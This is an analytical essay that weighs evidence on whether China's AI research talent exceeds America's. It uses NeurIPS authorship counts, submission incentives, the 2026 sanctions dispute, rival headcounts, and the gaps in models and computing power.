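Citations come from many readers over several years, while an acceptance depends on a few reviewers who had a few weeks with the paper. Some of those readers have also tried to use the method, which reviewers rarely have time to do. Much of the accepted list would change if the submissions were reviewed again, so citations have a real advantage for judging individual papers or researchers.

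The case for using acceptances is stronger when comparing countries, because luck in reviewing mostly averages out, while differences in citation habits may not. Results based on citations also depend on the threshold. MacroPolo reports that they favor China most when the threshold is low and the data cover more than 100,000 papers.

### Oral papers

For its stricter test, MacroPolo uses only oral papers, the ones chosen for talks, and treats their authors as the top 2% of researchers. It found that the share of this group who earned their first degree in China rose from 10% in 2019 to 26% in 2022. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported the later figure as more than a quarter of the world's top AI experts.

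MacroPolo (2019), using a slightly different definition of origin, found a similar gap at NeurIPS 2018. Of the 113 authors with oral papers, 10 (9%) were Chinese, compared with about a quarter of all authors.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral papers in the main track | about 33 | 190 | 77 |
| Share of submissions | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Chinese-trained share of oral authors | 10% | 26% | – |
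| Chinese-trained share of all authors | 29% | 47% | 51% |

In 2019, China's share of oral authors was about a third as large as its share of all authors. In 2022, it was a little over half as large. The United States remained "far and away" the leading place for oral authors to work.

The 2019 and 2022 figures aren't fully comparable, because a paper's chance of being chosen for an oral was more than three times as high in 2022. At the 2019 rate, NeurIPS would have chosen about 52 orals in 2022 instead of 190. In both years, China had a smaller share of the orals than of the whole program, so choosing more orals could have raised its share of them even if Chinese research hadn't improved. This may explain some of the rise from 10% to 26%.

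Counting orals raises the standard, but the choice of orals also involves more luck. In the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that when one committee picked a paper as an oral or a spotlight (a similar honor without a full talk), the other disagreed 88.8% of the time. They also concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

MacroPolo looked up every oral author, but its figures still depend on which papers the committees happened to choose. If we treat that choice as a random draw and assume, as before, that co-authors are alike to the degree ρ = 0.4, the change between 2019 and 2022 has a margin of error of about 9 points. The rise was 16 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

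The Economist doesn't report the first degrees of 2025's oral authors, and the Carnegie Endowment's main findings don't separate them from other authors. If the ratio of the Chinese-trained share of oral authors to the Chinese-trained share of all authors had stayed at its 2022 level, about 28% of oral authors would have been Chinese-trained in 2025, or about 39% if the ratio had kept rising as it did between 2019 and 2022. These are only projections, but they show that the Chinese-trained share could be much smaller among oral authors than the 51% among all authors.

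The best-paper awards add very little evidence. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from Qwen (the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba), Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers. Three papers are far too few for a national comparison, and the lead researchers' employers don't show where they took their first degrees.

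Counting the authors on the 2025 orals would take much less work than counting The Economist's main sample. Paper Copilot lists 77 orals in the main track, which would have about 500 authors if their author lists were of average length. But the orals make up only 0.4% of submissions, so a good comparison with 2022 would also need about 320 of the 683 spotlights. Counting all the orals and spotlights would be simpler and would cover the top 3.5% of submissions.

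### Three ways to count an author list

On most machine-learning papers, the first author did the largest part of the work and the last author is the senior researcher who runs the group. People listed between them may have run half of the experiments or made a few useful suggestions. Some papers depart from these conventions and mark several people as equal contributors or list everyone alphabetically.

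The Economist uses a full count, in which every author counts as one, so papers with long author lists add more to the totals. A fractional count gives each paper a value of one and divides it equally among the authors. A first-author count assigns the whole paper to the workplace of the person listed first.

Suppose two researchers in America write one paper and eight researchers in China write another. A full count gives China 80% of the total. A fractional count gives each researcher in America half a paper and each researcher in China an eighth, so each country gets one paper. A first-author count also gives each country one.

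Now suppose each paper has an American first author and four co-authors in China. A full count again gives China 80%, and so does a fractional count, because each author gets a fifth of a paper. But a first-author count gives both papers to America.

| Rule | China's share with separate teams | China's share with mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | 80% | 80% |
| Fractional count | 50% | 80% |
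| First-author count | 50% | 0% |

Fractional counting removes the advantage of long author lists. It doesn't measure how much each person contributed, so a student who helped for a week gets the same fraction as the person who had the idea. First-author counting is better at identifying who led a project, but it ignores everyone else, including the professor who may have designed it.

The choice of rule matters much less in the real data. In The Economist's count of lead authors, 2,152 papers (37% of those in its ranking) came from China and 1,810 (31%) came from the United States. The shares in its full count of authors by employer are almost the same, at 37% and 32%. The Economist reports that 2025 was the first year in which China had more lead authors than either America or Europe. China's lead of 342 papers is also too large for luck in reviewing to explain.

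Author lists may be slightly longer in China. Paper Copilot's affiliation list for the conference has about 5.6 names in China for every paper with a lead author there, compared with about 5.0 for the United States. The comparison is rough, because the sources cover slightly different papers and international teams blur the difference, but it suggests that full counting favors China over the United States by about a tenth.

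The same difference in team size would change the headline figure only modestly. If teams of Chinese-trained authors were 12% larger than other teams, and everyone on a team had the same background, a fractional count would lower the 51% to about 48%. Mixed teams would make the change smaller.

A count of first authors by country of first degree would also be useful, because the published first-author count covers only where they work. The Economist has presumably already traced the first author on each of its 600 papers, so it could calculate this without looking up anyone new.

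Paper Copilot lists 25 NeurIPS 2025 papers under Li Shen and 24 under Dacheng Tao, though the count for a common name can include several people's papers. Someone with 25 accepted papers in one year is unlikely to have done most of the work on all of them, and may instead run a large research group or advise several. Doing so also takes ability, but a different kind from what the first author of a single paper has shown.

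### When AI helps write the papers

All these rules assume that the people on the author list did the work. AI was already changing how reviews were written before the 2025 conference, and authors had access to the same tools. Huang cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four conferences held in 2023 and 2024, including NeurIPS 2023.

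The number of papers has since grown much faster. ICLR reviewed 11,423 for its 2025 conference, 18,791 for 2026 and 40,458 for 2027. On the earlier trend, the 2027 total would have been about 26,400. Many people blame AI writing tools for the jump, but Arbuzov and colleagues stress that their data can't test this explanation.

Other organizations have linked their new rules directly to AI. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap and reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

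STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions for 2027 and requires each paper to come with a video of an author explaining the work. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

The video is a better test of talent than the author list because it shows whether someone understands the paper, but it tests only one person. A count like The Economist's would still include everyone else on the list, usually another five or six people at NeurIPS.

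Limits on submissions mainly affect the most prolific authors, because most researchers submit far fewer papers than the limits allow. ICLR's limit for 2027 was 20 submissions per author. At NeurIPS's average acceptance rate, getting 25 papers accepted would take about 100 submissions, so a limit like ICLR's could force a few large groups to cut back sharply.

AI could also change countries' shares of NeurIPS papers, though the direction is hard to predict. Help with English should benefit authors who write it less well, many of them in China. Automated experiments may benefit whoever has the best models and the most computing power. If researchers in one country start using these tools sooner than others, that country's share could rise before it has trained or recruited more researchers.

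NeurIPS 2025 is less exposed to this problem than later conferences because its papers were due in May 2025. For NeurIPS 2026 and later conferences, it would help to report people and papers separately. If the average number of author-list places per person, about 1.5 in 2025, rises sharply while the number of people barely changes, the additional papers will be a sign of higher output per researcher. Counting every name on every paper will then overstate the growth in talent.

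## Who submits to NeurIPS and who keeps research unpublished

The Economist's count leaves out researchers who don't submit to NeurIPS, however good their research is. Chinese universities give their staff strong reasons to submit, while American frontier labs often have reasons to keep their best results private.

### How submission rates change a country's share

The number of NeurIPS authors in a country depends on how many capable researchers it has, what share of them submit and what share of those have papers accepted. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 researchers who could write a good enough paper, but universities in country A reward conference papers while many of the researchers in country B work for companies that don't publish.

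| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Researchers who submit | 600 | 300 |
| Authors, if a quarter get in | 150 | 75 |
| Share of all authors | 67% | 33% |

Suppose two countries have the same number of capable researchers, but country A has twice as many NeurIPS authors because more of country B's researchers don't submit. If those who don't submit include country B's best researchers, the count is misleading about quality as well as numbers.

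In the real data, a much smaller difference would change the order. The Economist found that 37% of authors were at Chinese organizations and 32% at American ones, a ratio of 1.16. If the two countries had the same number of capable researchers and the same acceptance rate, those in China would produce that lead by being only 16% more likely to submit.

A breakdown of NeurIPS submissions by country would help measure the real difference, but none has turned up. The nearest substitute comes from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. According to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, China submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. IJCAI accepted 541 of them, or 13.3%. Austria had the highest acceptance rate, at 32.8%, but it submitted so few papers that one or two decisions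 could change that figure noticeably.

The four largest fields at IJCAI together had 443 accepted papers, or 44.7% of the program, which implies about 990 papers in all. China therefore had about 55% of the accepted papers. Its low acceptance rate lowered its share by only a few percentage points, because it had submitted so many.

These figures are what one would expect if researchers in China had strong incentives to submit even papers with a modest chance of acceptance, but a large number of inexperienced students could produce the same pattern. IJCAI covers different topics from NeurIPS, so its 60% isn't a good estimate of China's share of NeurIPS submissions.

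### Why researchers in China submit

Scientists in China often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, as The Economist points out. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, sorts conferences into classes. The conference directory myhuiban lists NeurIPS in class A, the highest, and 雷峰网 says the classes are directly tied to promotion and performance reviews at Chinese universities. A lecturer with a good result therefore has a reason to send it to NeurIPS instead of just posting it online.

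Graduation rules could affect who submits to NeurIPS as much as promotion rules do, because students make up 47% of China's AI researchers in Digital Science's count. But none of these sources measures how many universities require a conference paper for a doctorate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The CCF recently moved IJCAI from class A to class B on its list, which offers a possible test of the list's influence. If the list had a strong effect, submissions from China should have fallen, but they still exceeded 4,000. 雷峰网 concludes that people may overestimate how much the list matters.

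That conclusion is premature. The article doesn't give the date of the downgrade, and a downgrade after the submission deadline couldn't have affected submissions. It also gives no Chinese total for the previous year, so submissions could have fallen and still been above 4,000. And a class B paper still has some value for a career.

A fee that IJCAI introduced in 2026 is better evidence that incentives matter. A paper was free if none of its authors had submitted anything else. Authors with several papers paid $100 for each one after the first. The share of submissions in the free category rose from 25% to 40%. In earlier years it was not unusual for a leading researcher to have eight or more accepted papers, but in 2026 no corresponding author had more than four.

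Other changes may have contributed, and some authors may have sent their extra papers elsewhere. But $100 is very little compared with a promotion, so if a $100 fee can change what people submit, career rules can probably change it much more.

Researchers elsewhere face similar pressure. Brazil's official ranking of publications, Qualis, also puts NeurIPS in its top class, and young academics in most countries need publications to get a job. The pressure may be stronger in China, but the evidence is mostly descriptions of the rules. A direct test would compare how often researchers of similar age and ability submit in each country.

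Chinese companies may add to the effect. The Economist suggests that China's culture of open-source models encourages authors to publish in academic forums. The link is looser than it is for university staff, because a company can release a model and a technical report without submitting a conference paper, and such a release doesn't add to a count of NeurIPS authors. But a company that has already made a method public loses little by letting its researchers write a conference paper about it.

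### What frontier labs keep private

A better training method is worth more to a frontier lab if its competitors don't have it. The lab's researchers also need publications less, because their employer can see their work directly. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers there often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The lab still published hundreds of papers a year.

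A paper embargoed for six months can still go to a later conference, which moves its authors from one year's count to another's. If the company refuses to release a paper at all, its authors may be left out altogether, unless they have other papers at the conference.

No comparable NeurIPS paper counts have been found for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but rankings of institutions give some indication. In Carnegie China's ranking, Google fell from first to seventh between 2022 and 2025, and Microsoft and Meta dropped out of the top ten. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the top ten in either year.

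Secrecy is only one possible reason for the fall. Chinese universities were rising at the same time and pushed American ones down too. Google fell further than MIT or Stanford, which is consistent with greater secrecy, but it was still second in AI World's count for 2025.

American companies also publish some of the field's most highly rated papers. At ICLR 2026, Microsoft had 15 oral papers and Meta had 14, compared with 13 for MIT, according to besthub.dev's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five*. American institutions had 40.5% of the oral papers and Chinese institutions had 28.8%, although China led in poster papers.

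America's lead in the orals would be surprising if American labs were withholding nearly all of their best work. The lead could be larger if those labs published more. It is also consistent with researchers in China submitting more middling papers, which would raise China's share of posters more than its share of orals.

Secrecy at AI labs affects a count by country less when researchers also hold university posts. Praas and colleagues observe that many leading researchers now combine an academic post with one at a major AI lab. A Stanford professor who spends two days a week at a lab may be unable to publish the work done there, but is still counted for America through a paper from the university. A full-time employee of the same lab is much more likely to be missing from the count.

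### Which results these biases can explain

The table below estimates the effect on each of The Economist's percentages. The first two scenarios add researchers at American frontier labs who could have been NeurIPS authors but had no paper there. In both, 35% of the added researchers have a Chinese first degree and 35% an American one, the same shares as among the counted authors at American institutions. The last two scenarios remove authors at Chinese organizations, to show what might happen if career rules there were weaker.

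| | Work in China | Work in the US | First degree from China | First degree from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist's count | 37% | 32% | 51% | 12% |
| 5 more lab researchers per 100 authors | 35% | 35% | 50% | 13% |
| 20 more lab researchers per 100 authors | 31% | 43% | 48% | 16% |
| A fifth fewer authors in China | 32% | 35% | 48% | 13% |
| Half as many authors in China | 23% | 39% | 41% | 15% |

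China's lead over America as a place where authors work could easily result from who submits. The lead would have disappeared if American labs had added five researchers for every 100 authors. With 25,677 individual authors at the conference, that is about 1,300 people, a plausible number for all the American labs together. The lead would also have disappeared if about one in seven authors working in China had not submitted.

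The share with a Chinese first degree is much harder to explain this way. Many researchers at American institutions are Chinese-trained, so adding more of them hardly changes the share. Under the table's assumption, no number of additional lab researchers could bring it below 35%. Even if none of the added researchers were Chinese-trained, nearly 20,000 would be needed to bring the share back to its 2019 level of 29%.

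Career incentives in China have a larger effect on the 51%, because nearly all authors at Chinese organizations are also Chinese-trained. Suppose these incentives doubled the number of authors there in both 2019 and 2025, which is a generous assumption. Without them, the Chinese-trained share would have risen from 25% to 41%, or 16 points instead of 22. If the incentives had doubled only the 2025 number, the rise would have been 12 points, which is still more than half of the actual rise.

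The share of Chinese-trained authors who stay in China is more sensitive to who submits. If half as many authors were in China, it would be 52% instead of 68%.

Greater secrecy is also a poor explanation for the changes in authorship up to 2022, which came before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 and well before the reported embargo at Google DeepMind. By NeurIPS 2022, the Chinese-trained share had already reached 47%, and America's share as a workplace had fallen from 59% to 42%. Secrecy could account for some of the later, smaller fall in America's share to 32%.

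### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

On March 23, 2026, NeurIPS released its handbook for authors, with a change in the submission rules that threatened to alter China's share directly. NeurIPS warned that American law prevented the foundation behind the conference from providing services, including peer review and publishing, to sanctioned institutions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to compliance with sanctions.

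The handbook linked to a search tool from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that the database also included organizations on the "entity list", which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains.

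Read literally, the rule shut out major Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. It also threatened universities, since American agencies have sanctioned the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*. One author from a barred institution could have kept everyone else on the paper out of the conference.

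The CCF responded on March 25 by urging Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help run peer review. The protest extended beyond China and the people on the sanctions lists. On March 26, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she wouldn't review for the conference.

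NeurIPS apologized on March 27, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and changed the policy's link and text. The revised *Institutional Eligibility* excludes people and organizations on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with them. The Wire China says the list is aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The organizers said the revised policy matched those of other international conferences and of NeurIPS in earlier years.

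Academic publishers had faced similar disputes before. In 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes, including Iran and Cuba. In 2019, the engineering society and publisher IEEE dropped restrictions on Huawei researchers after Chinese academics protested.

Also on March 27, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, ended travel funding for scholars attending NeurIPS 2026. CAST's *Statement* (2026) added that papers accepted there would no longer count as "representative achievements" in applications for CAST-funded projects.

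CAST still recognizes NeurIPS papers' academic influence if the relevant Chinese societies evaluate them fairly, though some reports described its statement as a refusal to recognize the papers at all. CAST's decision doesn't change universities' own promotion rules. NeurIPS is still in class A in myhuiban's listing for the 2026 conference.

The dispute may have had a larger effect than the formal rule. CAST kept its position after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher, at a Chinese university, was still undecided because collaborators in different regions and companies faced different constraints.

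These accounts from two anonymous people show that the career incentives behind China's submissions can also discourage researchers from submitting, but not how common such decisions were. NeurIPS set May 6 as the deadline for full papers, which gave researchers almost six weeks after the apology to decide whether to submit.

The dispute is a useful test of The Economist's measure. If a fifth of the authors in China had stayed away from NeurIPS 2025, America would have led China in the share of authors working there, by 35% to 32%, and the Chinese-trained share would have been 48%. The shares would have changed without any change in where researchers worked or how good they were. A boycott of papers with Chinese authors would also remove some of their co-authors abroad, so the exact result would depend on how many teams were international.

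### What the 2026 conference can show

NeurIPS 2026 has 7,896 main-track papers, according to *NeurIPS 2026*, a review of the conference by Sokolov and Kogan (2026), who contribute to the research site of the cloud company Nebius. That is 49% more than the 5,290 in 2025. No submission total or breakdown of the papers by country had been found by December 7, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether China's share changed.

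The 2026 total makes a complete boycott by Chinese teams very unlikely. In 2025, about 37% of papers had a lead author in China, which would be about 1,975 of the main-track papers. Other countries had about 3,315. To reach the 2026 total without Chinese teams, those countries would have needed 2.4 times as many accepted papers as in 2025.

A partial boycott is still possible. If the number of accepted papers from other countries grew by more than 79%, the number from China must have fallen. That would be fast growth, but ICLR's submissions more than doubled between its 2026 and 2027 conferences. China's share could also have fallen while its number of papers rose, if the number from other countries rose faster.

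Some prominent Chinese researchers are taking part. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is one of the invited speakers in Sydney. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) identifies Liu as the first scholar working at a university or research institute in mainland China to give an invited talk at the main venue. But his invitation is not evidence of how many other Chinese researchers submitted papers.

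Comparing NeurIPS with other conferences will be the best way to identify a boycott once author data for 2026 are available. A real decline in the number of researchers in China should also appear at ICLR. If China's share fell at NeurIPS 2026 but held steady at ICLR 2027, the likely cause would be a change in where people submitted. Some of the missing papers might go to ICLR and raise China's share there.

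Using NeurIPS 2026 to judge The Economist's projection of a two-to-one Chinese lead by 2028 requires the same comparison. The projection implies a ratio of 1.4 to 1 in 2026. A lower ratio could mean that the trend is slowing, or only that some researchers in China chose a different conference.

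## Other counts of AI talent and how they compare

Several counts of AI talent cover AI publications of every kind or the staff of a single company, so a boycott of NeurIPS would hardly affect them. Their definitions of an AI researcher differ so much that the United States has 10,000 in one count and 220,520 in another.

### Digital Science's headcount

The claim that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined comes from Digital Science, which runs Dimensions, a large database of publications, grants and patents. The company's press release, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), reports 30,000 active AI researchers in China. Future Campus's *China Has AI Lift Off* reports 20,000 in the EU and 10,000 in the United States.

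These round numbers don't quite support the claim. The EU and America together match China, and adding Britain puts the three ahead. The press release compares China with all three combined only for publications, and China's 2024 output matched theirs. The Economist shows Digital Science data up to 2025, so it may have had newer headcounts in which China had pulled ahead.

Neither the press release nor The Economist defines "active", but the NeurIPS figures suggest a strict definition. The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, and about a third of them, or 8,200 to 8,800, worked for American organizations. If Digital Science's count covered all of America's AI researchers, more than four-fifths of them would have had a paper at one conference in one year, which is hard to believe. Digital Science probably leaves out people with only a paper or two, or defines AI narrowly. Its total of 60,000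 AI publications worldwide in 2024 suggests a narrow definition, since Stanford HAI counts about 258,000.

Students make up 47% of China's total and about 30% of the West's. Without them, China would have about 15,900 researchers, the EU 14,000 and the United States 7,000, and China's lead over the United States would shrink from 3:1 to 2.3:1. *China's Sci-tech Innovation Leads the Way* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites the same data as evidence that China has nearly twice as many AI doctoral students and postdocs as the United States has AI researchers of any kind.

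Whether to include students depends on the purpose of the count. Doctoral students do much of the work on academic AI papers, but a count that includes them overstates how many people a company could choose from to lead a large training run.

China also has fewer active researchers per head than the EU or the United States. The totals work out to about 44 per million people in the EU, 29 in the United States and 21 in China.

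### The people behind GPT-5 and Meta's new lab

Staff lists can include people whose employers keep their work private. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 model and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. It also cites a leaked list of researchers at the "superintelligence lab" that Meta announced in June 2025, half of whom were listed as being from China.

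The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Meta relies on Chinese talent three times as much as OpenAI does. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and took every degree at Berkeley would probably be "from China" on Meta's list but wouldn't count toward OpenAI's 15%. An Indian engineer with a master's degree from Tsinghua would count toward the 15% despite not being from China. Neither would be classed as Chinese-trained in a NeurIPS count.

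The lists also cover different jobs. Meta's list contains researchers, while the GPT-5 list also includes marketing, design and leadership staff. If all 72 GPT-5 contributors with Chinese degrees are researchers, they would be 25% of the researchers if researchers make up 60% of the 483 contributors, and 35% if researchers make up 43%. The Chinese-trained share of NeurIPS authors at American institutions is also 35%. The 15% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI employs unusually few Chinese-trained researchers.

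### DeepSeek's authors

The Chinese lab DeepSeek lists many authors on its papers, which makes its staff easier to study. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), a study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, examines the 356 people credited on the company's seven foundational papers. The most recent of these papers describes the V4 model, from April 2026.

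They found affiliations for 271 of the 356 authors. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. If all 85 authors whose affiliations were not found had also spent their careers in China, the share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The true share is probably above 53.5%, because people who have never left China tend to be harder to trace.

Among the authors in the Hoover study who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. In the follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang, 87 of 100 Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions were still there six years later. The two figures are compatible because everyone in the Hoover study had written a paper for a Chinese company, which leaves out nearly all the people who went abroad and stayed. The study shows where DeepSeek found its staff and can't be used to estimate how likely a Chinese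 researcher in America is to go home.

The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. Yet in the Hoover study, only 10 of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

Both findings can be true, because someone with three degrees from Peking University who then spent a year at a lab in Singapore has a foreign affiliation but no foreign degree. The two groups also contain different people, and the Hoover Institution's summary doesn't separate the other 21 into those who had been abroad and those Hoover couldn't trace. The R1 finding is good evidence that Chinese universities can train people for work near the frontier, but not that those people had no research experience abroad.

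### A ranking by citations

Citation rankings are meant to identify the most influential researchers instead of counting everyone. In July 2025, the China office of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the Shenzhen company Dongbi Data published a study of 96,961 papers that appeared in leading journals and conferences between 2015 and 2024. They scored researchers by their papers and citations. Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that 50 of the top 100 work in China and 20 in the United States. Half of those 20 are of Chinese descent.

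Descent is a much looser category than the country of someone's first degree. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, one of the 20, moved to the United States as a teenager and took her first degree at Princeton. She would count as American-trained under the NeurIPS method, but is listed as being of Chinese descent in this ranking.

The United States leads China in the study's totals. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reports that the data include more than 63,000 AI researchers in America and 52,000 in China. American papers received 2.28 million citations, about 65 per paper, and Chinese papers received 949,000, about 30 per paper.

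It's odd that the country with fewer than half as many citations has more than twice as many of the top 100 researchers. This may be because the scoring also rewards people for the number of papers they write. One very successful paper can also raise several people's scores. The study features Zhang Xiangyu and Ren Shaoqing, who wrote the ResNet paper with Kaiming He at Microsoft's Beijing lab and now work for Chinese companies. But Dongbi's scoring system is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how much either effect matters.

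The ten-year window may also explain why America has more researchers than China in Dongbi's count but only a third as many in Digital Science's. Someone who published in 2016 and then left research could still be in Dongbi's American total. China's total was under 10,000 in 2015, so fewer of its researchers can have left since then.

### Stanford's count leaves out China

People who claim that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country often cite Stanford HAI's AI Index. The 2026 edition counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, compared with 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. In a summary, Stanford HAI says the United States leads every other country "by far".

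The ranking behind that lead excludes China because the figures come from Zeki, a data company that identifies talent outside China. The count is useful for comparing America with India or Germany, but it can't show whether America or China has more AI researchers.

Zeki also uses a much broader definition than the other sources. It looks for people who have produced research, data repositories or new models, and its specializations include software engineering and healthcare. Only 42% of the people it counts in the United States have a doctorate. This breadth is probably the main reason its American total is 22 times Digital Science's.

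The AI Index's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year allows a better comparison with China. American institutions contributed to 64 of the papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's number rose from 33 to 41. The index counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. MacroPolo counts Hong Kong as part of China. Under that rule, China would have led in 2024 if at least six of those 15 papers had no author on the mainland.

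Citation lists have also become a worse guide to who builds AI models. Companies produced 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 and only six in 2024, although they now produce over 90% of the models listed as notable in the AI Index.

The table compares the counts that cover whole countries.

| Count | China | United States | Ahead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist: NeurIPS 2025 authors, by employer | 37% | 32% | China | Misses unpublished work |
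| Future Campus, citing Digital Science: AI researchers | 30,000 | 10,000 | China | Unclear definition |
| TMTPost, citing UNIDO and Dongbi: authors of leading papers, 2015–2024 | 52,000 | 63,000 | United States | May include people who have left research |
| Peng, citing UNIDO and Dongbi: top 100 researchers | 50 | 20 | China | Proprietary scoring |
| Stanford HAI: AI authors and inventors | Not covered | 220,520 | – | Leaves out China |
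| Stanford HAI: 100 most-cited papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 | United States | Lists Hong Kong separately |

Every multi-year count here shows China gaining, so the rise in the NeurIPS data isn't unique to that conference. The counts differ on which country is ahead now, ranging from 3 to 1 in China's favor to about 1.2 to 1 in America's.

### From researchers to models

China's best models are a few months behind America's, even though Chinese organizations have slightly more NeurIPS authors, so the number of researchers alone does not determine results. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download, by taking a model's score on an index of general ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

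On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

The actual gap between the two countries may differ from 93 days. It is shorter if a Chinese company has a better closed model. American labs may also have reached the same score privately before releasing a model, which would make their lead longer.

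Most other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. The earlier *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on the questions in a private test, so those results are harder to inflate.

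A lab also needs different strengths to follow closely than to lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, considers Moonshot's previous model "somewhat distilled", meaning partly trained on the output of stronger models. A lab can use distillation to catch up even if it lacks the researchers to make the original advance. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* gives Moonshot more credit, attributing the model to good work on data, algorithms and tools. Both explanations could be true, and neither is much evidence of the size of China's research workforce.

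Comparing more countries makes the link between researchers and results look weaker. The next table compares The Economist's count of NeurIPS papers, by lead author's location, with the AI Index's count of notable models. The AI Index takes these models from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, using criteria such as record performance and historical importance.

| | NeurIPS 2025 papers with a lead author there | Notable models, 2025 | Papers per model |
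|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,810 | 50 | 36 |
| South Korea | 244 | 5 | 49 |
| China | 2,152 | 30 | 72 |
| Europe, including Britain | 911 | 2 | 456 |

Europe had half as many lead authors as America. At America's ratio of notable models to lead authors, Europe would have produced about 25 notable models, but it produced two. Epoch AI may have overlooked some European and Chinese models, though hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

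The main reason is probably that a few companies build most of these models. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. A country with hundreds of excellent academic groups can still produce few notable models if it has no large AI company.

### Computing power

A doctoral student can test a new training method on a small model with a few chips and publish the result at NeurIPS. Building frontier models takes far more computing power, so a country's number of authors can grow much faster than its ability to train them.

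The AI Index counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This is a crude measure, because it doesn't show how many AI chips the buildings contain. The AI Index also finds that American models are trained with more computing power than Chinese ones, though this is partly based on estimates because American companies have stopped reporting the figures.

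In a simple model, research progress is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, so both count equally. A country with a quarter of its rival's computing power would then need four times as many researchers to keep up. China's lead of 1.16 to 1 in NeurIPS authors would make up for at most 14% less computing power. The equal weighting is an assumption, but unless researchers matter far more than chips, a small lead in authors can't offset a large shortage of computing power.

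The economist 席春迎 reaches a similar conclusion in *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. He accepts that China has become a major center of AI research, but argues that America's advanced chips, capital and ability to attract people from abroad also matter.

Computing power doesn't fully determine model quality either. Amazon is one of the world's largest data center operators, and its Ergo is the best American open-weight model. But Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

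### Many researchers or a small elite

The Economist argues that a large pool of researchers makes breakthroughs more likely and helps new technologies spread. Part of the argument is statistical. If research ability follows a bell curve and only people at least three standard deviations above the mean can lead major advances, a pool of 10,000 researchers would contain about 13 such people, and a pool of 30,000 would contain about 40.

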